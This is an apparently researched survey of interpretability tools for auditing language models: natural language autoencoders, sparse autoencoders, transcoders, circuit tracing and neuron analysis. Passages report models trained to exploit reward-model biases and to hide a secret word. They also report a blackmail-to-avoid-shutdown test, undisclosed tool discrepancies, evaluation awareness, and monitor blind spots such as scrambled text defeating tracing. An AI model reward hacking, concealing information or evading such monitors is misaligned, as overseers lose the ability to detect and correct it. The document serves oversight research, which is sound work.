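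Oracles also give made-up answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained several oracles for the closed model Claude Opus 4.6. They found that small changes in a question's wording could shift scores by 10% either way. When asked why the model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found these made-up answers harder to spot than those in undirected descriptions, because the question gives the oracle material for a plausible story.

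### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the main subject of the same paper, produce descriptions without a question. Anthropic published the method in May 2026. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and generates a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
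- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. It keeps only the model's layers up to the one being read, plus a final linear step that produces the vector.

Training starts with imitation, because an unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense when it receives an activation as a token. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions steer the results, since the summaries are Opus's guesses about what another model is doing.

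Reinforcement learning then trains both parts together, with no correct descriptions to copy. For each activation h, the verbalizer generates several descriptions z, and each receives a reward based on how well the reconstructor can recover h from it:

reward = −(squared distance between h and the reconstruction from z)

Suppose three descriptions of one activation lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The first two errors are below the average of 0.4, so the training method used for the open-weight versions makes those descriptions more likely and the third less likely. Meanwhile, ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors on all three. A penalty on the verbalizer for drifting too far from its original style keeps the text readable.

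The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

The reconstruction score is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The imitation stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why reconstruction does not reward truth

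A description can help the reconstructor even if it is false. Suppose the verbalizer describes every spider-related activation as coming from a nature programme about tarantulas, though none of them did. The reconstructor can learn that this phrase indicates a spider-related activation, so the error falls and both parts do better.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in general terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but doesn't show that it correctly describes what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective does not require a description to be related in meaning to the activation.

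Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording. This is good evidence against a secret code, but it doesn't address the tarantula problem, because a false claim is still false after translation.

A better test was to delete individual claims and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims made it worse on average than removing false ones, which suggests that training favours true claims to some extent, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a second, independently trained reconstructor, which has not adapted to patterns in the verbalizer's output.

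The invented details usually fit the subject. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than names or quotations. They also found that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more of the same training probably won't reduce it.

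These checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. The claims that matter most to an auditor are about what the model is doing internally, and nobody can check those this way. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so its description of an activation may include its own inferences, as an oracle's can.

### How NLAs performed on Claude

Anthropic evaluated NLAs for three closed models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. During training, the descriptions became more informative on all five tasks. Some gains were small, such as the Opus NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model given the original text would probably have done well on every task, so the results show that training helps, but not that NLAs reveal anything the text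 doesn't.

The pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 provides better evidence. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

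In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate circuit-tracing method supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

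Researchers can also use NLAs to test whether a model uses the information in a description. In a toy experiment, a user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation. This is fairly strong evidence that the model uses the information, because the edit did not name a number to output. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

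The most important audit finding was about evaluation awareness, which is when a model registers that it is being tested. In one test, Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Adding an internal direction for test awareness raised the measured rate, while subtracting it or making the prompts more realistic generally lowered it.

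These changes suggest that the measure tracks something real. The percentages mean little, though, because the method flags a transcript if even one description is a hit. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, checking 50 per transcript would still wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model's written output showed, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passages.

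### The auditing benchmark

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs could help find a hidden flaw in a version of Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this version to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training text contained documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

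Auditors with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. SAEs trained on the same general text did not reliably help. They revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea connecting them. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found, and gave no benefit when the auditor could search just the early training text, where the fictional study was easy to find.

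Two details of the set-up favoured NLAs. First, the verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained the Oxford study. This is reasonable because an auditor would also start from the target model in a real audit, but the description may have come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation. Second, the researchers changed an earlier grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though they fixed the new rules before grading all the runs.

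The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and so missed the common cause.

### NLAs for open-weight models

Anthropic released its code and trained NLAs for four open-weight models. kitft's *NLA Models* lists them on Hugging Face: Llama 3.3 70B at layer 53, Gemma 3 27B at layer 41, Gemma 3 12B at layer 32 and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20. Neuronpedia lets visitors try the NLAs for Llama and the larger Gemma without running them themselves. Each NLA covers a single layer about two-thirds of the way through its model, so an auditor would have to train another to look for something like the reward-model idea in an earlier layer. There is no official NLA for Gemma 3 4B, the model in the spider example.

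Others have added to the list. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports an FVE of about 78% after 800 steps of reinforcement learning. AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* adapts the method to a much smaller model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses an NLA for Qwen3-8B to look for information that a model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone writing in English.

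The compute required limits how far NLAs can be used. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Running the NLA also takes a lot of compute. Describing every token of a 1,000-token answer at one layer would produce about half a million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full readings impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

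Another doubt is whether the open-weight NLAs describe a model's internal state or mostly its input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites work by Anurin, who found that they act largely as summarisers of the input and rely heavily on invented quotations. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbalizer, though this lost 20 to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. If a description works for a different model, much of it must be about the text both models processed rather than anything peculiar to the first.

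Comparing two versions of the same model gave a more encouraging result. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had been retrained to conceal a secret word. The verbalizer received the difference between the retrained model's activations and the original's, which removes much of what the two have in common. Its descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the retrained models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models left out of that training. A summary of the input alone would be unlikely to reveal the word, so at least some of the information probably came from what retraining had changed.

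## Breaking a model into features and tracing circuits

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders to try to break a model's activity into parts they can label, called features. They then use circuit tracing to follow how each feature affects later ones. The aim is to learn how the model produced an activation and what later layers do with it, which even an accurate description of the activation does not explain.

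### Training a sparse autoencoder

If a model stores concepts as overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, each activation should be roughly a sum of a few of these directions. An SAE searches for them in two steps. In the notation of He and colleagues, with x for the activation:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The encoder produces f, a list with one number per feature. The function σ sets low numbers to zero, so most features are off at any token. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its feature's direction and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the activation. The list is often at least 32 times as long as the activation, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues note in *circuit-tracer* (2025).

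Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the feature activations, while He and colleagues penalise the number of active features. A larger λ increases the penalty for each active feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

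Suppose an activation is (3, 0.4), the SAE has a feature for each of the two numbers, and every active feature adds a penalty of 0.2. Using both features gives no error and a penalty of 0.4. Using only the first gives an error of 0.4² = 0.16 and a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 0.36. Training therefore favours leaving out the weaker part, even if the model relies on it, because the formula doesn't measure what the model does with the activation.

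Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at texts on which a feature is active and proposes a label for its meaning. Hanna and colleagues say that how to evaluate these labels is an open question.

### How a transcoder differs

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it takes the input to a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output, y. Its reconstruction error is ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction. Unlike an SAE feature, which represents something present in an activation, a transcoder feature represents a small piece of computation that detects one pattern and writes another.

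This makes transcoders better suited to tracing. The feed-forward layer's non-linear function mixes its inputs, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed to the output. A transcoder replaces that function, and the contributions from one feature to the next can then be added together.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built cross-layer transcoders for two closed models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features of these transcoders can write to all later layers as well as their own, which shortens the explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version put them all in layer 1.

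The shorter chain found with cross-layer transcoders may also be wrong. With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other across layers. The cross-layer version does not show this interaction, so it misdescribes the model if the interaction is real.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for the open-weight Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip. They estimated that training one with five million features for Gemma 2 9B, on three times as much text, would take 3,844 hours.

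### How much of the model a dictionary captures

Researchers call a trained set of features a dictionary. Even if it explains most of the variance in the activations, a small error can still disrupt later layers. A more direct test is how well the model predicts text with the reconstruction in place:

loss recovered = (loss with layer zeroed − loss with SAE) ÷ (loss with layer zeroed − normal loss)

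Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0. The loss rises to 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, and to 10.0 when zeros replace them. The SAE recovers (10.0 − 2.2) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0) = 97.5% of the loss.

This score sounds almost perfect, partly because the baseline is the model with the layer zeroed, which does little better than random guessing. If the baseline used the layer's average activation instead and had a loss of 4.0, the same SAE would score only 90%.

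The remaining 0.2 is also a large gap, because lowering loss by that much takes far more training computation. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that loss falls roughly in proportion to training computation raised to the power −0.05. On that estimate, going from 2.2 to 2.0 takes (2.2 ÷ 2.0)²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as much computation. The model with the SAE inserted therefore predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a sixth of the computation.

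In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4, a closed model. When they passed GPT-4's activations through the autoencoder, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computation. Many of the features also had no clear meaning.

Newer results from open-weight models show that the damage depends on the layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, much less in the next three, and gradually more in later layers. Allowing more active features barely changed the variance explained but generally preserved more of the model's performance. Variance explained can therefore miss errors that hurt the model's performance.

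Those tests replace activations in one place at a time. Replacing every feed-forward layer is harder because each layer receives the errors of the ones before it. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement version of the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original half the time. To exclude easy cases, they tested it on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For the open-weight GPT-2, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% agreement with about 79 active features. At that rate, a model would reproduce a run of ten tokens about once in 200 attempts if agreement at each token were independent.

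### Dead, split and absorbed features

Some features never activate on any text. These dead features waste capacity, and badly chosen training settings can produce large numbers of them. An extra training term can revive them. However, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, warn that it may keep features active without making them useful. The number of live features is therefore a poor measure of a dictionary's quality.

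Splitting occurs when a dictionary has several narrow features for what a researcher would consider one concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary would have broader features but would leave out more of the model's computation.

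Absorption is worse for anyone who relies on a feature's label. A narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover, so a feature for American cities may not activate on New York or Los Angeles. An auditor monitoring that feature would miss those cases without any sign that something was wrong. He et al. suspect that splitting and absorption explain why their larger dictionaries for attention outputs preserved performance less reliably than smaller ones.

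The features an SAE finds also depend partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained SAEs on the same activations from the open-weight Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. With 131,000 features per SAE, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. The others may still be meaningful, since one activation can be split in several useful ways, but the result is strong evidence against treating an SAE's dictionary as the list of concepts the model uses. Barez and colleagues list this instability as a failure mode of SAEs.

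### DeepMind's negative results and the replies

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had done badly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. Classifiers that used SAE features did worse on the unfamiliar requests than ordinary linear probes, which take far less compute to train. SAEs trained on chat data closed about half the gap. The team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though it did not call them useless.

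The result is unsurprising given how SAEs work. A probe can use any direction in the activation, while an SAE classifier depends on whether the dictionary includes suitable features. If training dropped the relevant part of the activation to reduce the penalty, the classifier can't recover it.

The main reply is that this task favored probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to find. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues distinguish methods that test a hypothesis, such as probes, from methods that suggest one, such as SAEs. Their co-authors include DeepMind's Neel Nanda, so the two positions are compatible. DeepMind's own report also found SAEs fairly useful for spotting misleading patterns in datasets.

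Another reply is that features can be used to steer a model's behaviour. He and colleagues found a feature linked to refusals and used it to make Qwen3 models refuse requests. This shows that the feature affects behaviour, but they aimed to make the models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which is much easier than telling the two apart.

The case for SAEs therefore depends on whether they help people discover things they would otherwise miss. The evidence so far is mixed. In Anthropic's audit of a model with hidden biases, described in the previous section, SAEs revealed individual biases but not the idea behind them.

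### Circuits found by hand

Researchers found the earliest circuits in language models by studying whole attention heads, without a dictionary of features. Induction heads are the best-known example. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should predict "Sally". In an early layer, one head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Sally" records that it follows "Aunt". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Aunt" uses that record to attend to "Sally" and copies it into the prediction.

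The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about John and Mary builds on the same parts. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has already appeared. Other heads pass this information to the last token and reduce its attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the answer.

These accounts explain what information moved and why the model attended to that place. But they took a lot of manual work for narrow tasks, and an attention head can have many unrelated roles in other texts. Circuit tracing uses features as its units to avoid this problem.

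### Building an attribution graph

Tracing starts with a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for the feed-forward layers. This model's output matches the original's only about half the time, so Ameisen and colleagues adapt it to each prompt by adding the transcoders' errors back in and fixing the attention proportions at their values in the original model. The adapted version gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

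The next step is to draw an attribution graph for one predicted token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. A connection from feature s to feature t has this strength:

connection = activation of s × weight from s to t

The connections into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. For example, suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "capital" feature, and 0.8 from an error node. The total is 4.0, of which the error supplies 20%. Nobody can trace that 20% further, because error nodes have no inputs in the graph.

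Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so most of them have to go. A program first rescales the connections into each node so that their absolute values add up to one, and stores them in a matrix A. It then adds up the strengths of paths of every length:

total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here A² contains the two-step paths, A³ contains the three-step paths, and I is the identity matrix. The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. One graph for an acronym prompt still had 55 nodes at the default setting. People then group nodes with similar roles by hand.

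### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or memorised a link between the two cities.

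In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The researchers then tested this on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

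The swap is the best evidence because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name California's capital. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the features before running the tests. The swap meets the standard of use for this prompt, but it does not show how much of the answer normally comes from the direct path.

Other tests gave less clear results. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92 (from 6 plus 6), but the model output 91.

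More systematic checks also gave mixed results. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature. When the researchers changed an activation in both the adapted replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers. The tests on individual prompts are also somewhat lenient, because the researchers usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

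### What the graphs leave out

Because the method fixes the attention proportions, it can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Haiku's graph shows only that an earlier "Sally" promoted "Sally" as the answer. The older analysis of induction heads explains much more. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right answer.

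In a worse case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work because attackers often use text unlike anything in the dictionary's training data.

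Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can explain the model's output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model made something up about a person, a researcher needs to know why those features were off. The graph won't show them unless the researcher already suspects they matter and adds them.

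Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and each covers a small fraction of what the model computed. Anthropic said in March 2025 that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts only tens of words long.

Computing the graphs is now much faster than reading them. *ADAG* (2026) reports tracing circuits for 10,000 arithmetic prompts through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in about six hours on four chips. A person who spent three hours on each graph would need about 15 years of full-time work to read them all. *ADAG* therefore uses language models to describe the components and summarise groups of them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also automates the grouping. Automation could remove the main bottleneck,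 which is reading, but a wrong label is harder to notice when nobody reads the graph. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic grouping method they tried was good enough for all their cases.

### Reproducing the results on open-weight models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for tracing circuits in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna and colleagues, who built it, say it can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia later added Gemma 3. *ADAG*, which traces neurons instead of transcoder features, has been applied to Qwen3 32B. Kimi K3 has almost ninety times as many parameters as Qwen3 32B.

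The Dallas result also appears in Gemma 2 2B. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated "Texas" features and then features for saying "Austin", alongside direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Because Gemma 2 2B is a small model from a different company, the original finding is less likely to be peculiar to Haiku or to Anthropic's dictionary.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe further results from several groups. One is that Llama 3.2 1B has features that mark where a clause ends. After "Because the suspect changed the file", these features help determine whether the model treats "the file" as what the suspect changed or as the subject of the next clause. Altering them changes how the model continues the sentence. The original work did not apply the method to this question.

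Goodfire examined how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and others did so regardless of the year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. An earlier study, which analysed the same behaviour in terms of attention heads and layers, had reached somewhat different conclusions. The feature dictionary may have caused some of the difference, since its training rewards narrow features.

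A dictionary can also break up a structure that the model represents as a whole. Researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, but in attribution graphs the same calculation looks like a table of separate cases, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Both descriptions may predict the same answers, but only the helix suggests a general method for adding any two numbers.

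Work on the missing attention step has started. Neuronpedia reports that the research group OpenMOSS has added interpretable attention to circuit tracing for Qwen3-1.7B. Tracing also may not need transcoders, because their features often resemble the model's own neurons, as the next section explains.

### Interference between weights

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, whereas a description of the weights would apply to every prompt. Researchers can calculate the direct link between any two features from the weights alone. This link, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the direction one feature writes and the direction the other reads. If the first writes (1, 0) and the second reads (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight is 0.6.

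These links can be large even between unrelated features. Thousands of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted links interference weights. They say that avoiding these weights was the main reason they had studied single prompts.

In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* demonstrated the problem in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Yet the strongest virtual weight from its last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model still predicts "E" because other parts of the computation outweigh this connection. Someone reading the weights in order of size would start with a connection that does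 nothing useful.

The researchers therefore measured how much each virtual weight changes the model's output. For some weights, they also measured whether removing the weight makes predictions better or worse. When they ranked the links from "IN" by their effect, "E" moved up to second place and "utions" moved far down. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect increased the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% increased it by 0.1.

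That is good evidence that most of the links are noise. But writing out every link had turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The 30% that remain come to roughly 99 million, 34 times the original parameter count. The researchers suspect that better features would need fewer links. They also used more than 500 million tokens of text to measure the effects in this tiny model, so the same approach would take a great deal of compute for a large one.

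### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices themselves into simpler pieces. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, approximate what a matrix W does to an input x as a sum of pieces:

W · x ≈ sum of g × (v · x) × u

Each piece has a direction v that it reads, a direction u that it writes, and a switch g that is 1 when the piece is active and 0 otherwise. If v is (1, 0), u is (0, 2) and the input is (3, 5), an active piece reads 3 and writes 3 times u, which is (0, 6).

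Many sets of pieces can add up to the same matrix. To narrow the choice, Cao and colleagues train the pieces together with an SAE, so that each piece switches on with one feature. The pieces also have to reproduce the matrix's own output. An earlier method checked its pieces partly against the model's final output, and its developers had demonstrated it only on a four-layer model.

Cao and colleagues tested their method on the open-weight models GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. For each piece, they gave a language model four texts that activated that piece and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For pieces of Gemma, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 20% for the earlier method, no better than guessing. The new method's pieces also overlapped much less in the texts that activated them.

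The method recovered the main parts of GPT-2's circuit for the John and Mary task without using the known answer in training. A piece that detects repeated names and a piece from an induction head both feed into a head that suppresses attention to "John". Researchers had already established what those heads do, so this is a useful check on the method. It is weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown circuit, because nobody would know which pieces to look at.

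The switches still depend on the text, so the pieces alone aren't enough to predict what the model will do with a new prompt. The comparison with the earlier method also covered only one matrix in each model. Qwen3-8B has about 250 matrices in its layers, and small errors in each could build up as they do when transcoders replace every feed-forward layer.

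## Reading individual neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so researchers can study them without training a second network. Anyone with enough hardware could record the activations of Kimi K3's neurons on the day Moonshot published the weights. SAEs, probes and steering vectors (directions added to an activation to change behaviour) all need a dictionary or labelled examples first, as Shone and Dunlap note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They also try using neurons as detectors and auditing tools, which the next section covers.

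Most researchers nevertheless avoided neurons for several years, and only since late 2025 have several groups gone back to them.

### Why researchers left neurons

Early studies of image models found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts, and some that did not. The most famous exception, in a model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. A 2023 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studied a model with only one layer and described a neuron that responded to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored the model's neurons out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the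 OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, cites both results in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

There were two other objections to reading individual neurons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, so a neuron in layer 5 might be hard to relate to one in layer 20. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, so that no single neuron held anything worth reading. If superposition explained all this, the neuron was the wrong unit, and researchers had good reason to train SAEs and transcoders to find better ones.

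They changed their minds for several reasons. The learned features had problems, including high training costs and dictionaries that changed with the random starting values. Some of the comparisons in which neurons had done worse were also unfair. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work on circuits had tested the output of the feed-forward layer, which adds together all the neurons' contributions, instead of the neurons' own activations. AI agents can also now run experiments on far more neurons than people could examine by hand.

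### A neuron with two ends

In most current models, a neuron multiplies two measurements of its input. It compares the incoming vector with one pattern to get a number called the gate, and with another to get a number called up:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If the gate is 4 and up is 3, the activation is 3.93 × 3 ≈ 11.8. If up is −3 instead, the activation is −11.8. If the gate is −4 and up is 3, SiLU gives −0.07 and the activation is only about −0.2, so a large negative gate nearly switches the neuron off.

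The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector, w, to the residual stream. An activation of 11.8 adds 11.8w and one of −11.8 subtracts it, so the positive and negative ends push the model in opposite directions. They also respond to different inputs. When the gate is well above zero, SiLU(gate) is close to the gate itself, and the product can be rewritten:

gate × up = ((up + gate)² − (up − gate)²) ÷ 4

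With 4 and 3, this gives (49 − 1) ÷ 4 = 12. A strong positive activation therefore means the input matches the sum of the two patterns, and a strong negative one means it matches their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that these two directions are nearly at right angles in practice, so it counts every neuron as two features. Cammarata calls the two ends poles. Someone who looks at a neuron's largest activations without separating positive from negative may see two unrelated subjects and call the neuron polysemantic, even if each pole responds to only one.

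### Neurons compared with learned features

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) scored the neurons of five open-weight models on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Neurons and learned features scored in a similar range on all eight measures. The table gives three of the scores for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Sparse probing measures how well a few features predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment. Absorption measures how much narrow features take over cases from general ones, so lower scores are better.

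| Features | Sparse probing | Absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.637 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| Neurons of a model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.007 | 1 |

The last row, for a model with random weights, makes the results hard to interpret. On sparse probing, the trained model's neurons score only 0.019 below the SAE, but only 0.029 above the random model's neurons. The random model's neurons also avoid absorption almost perfectly. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that SAEs add little on these tests than that neurons are easy to understand. Sparse probing also tests only whether a concept can be decoded from the activations.

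Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons of the layer they imitate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", appears to contradict this, but the difference comes mainly from whether one counts features or their activations. The paper examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, such features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Most of the features active on a typical token are therefore near copies of neurons, even though most of the dictionary may be new.

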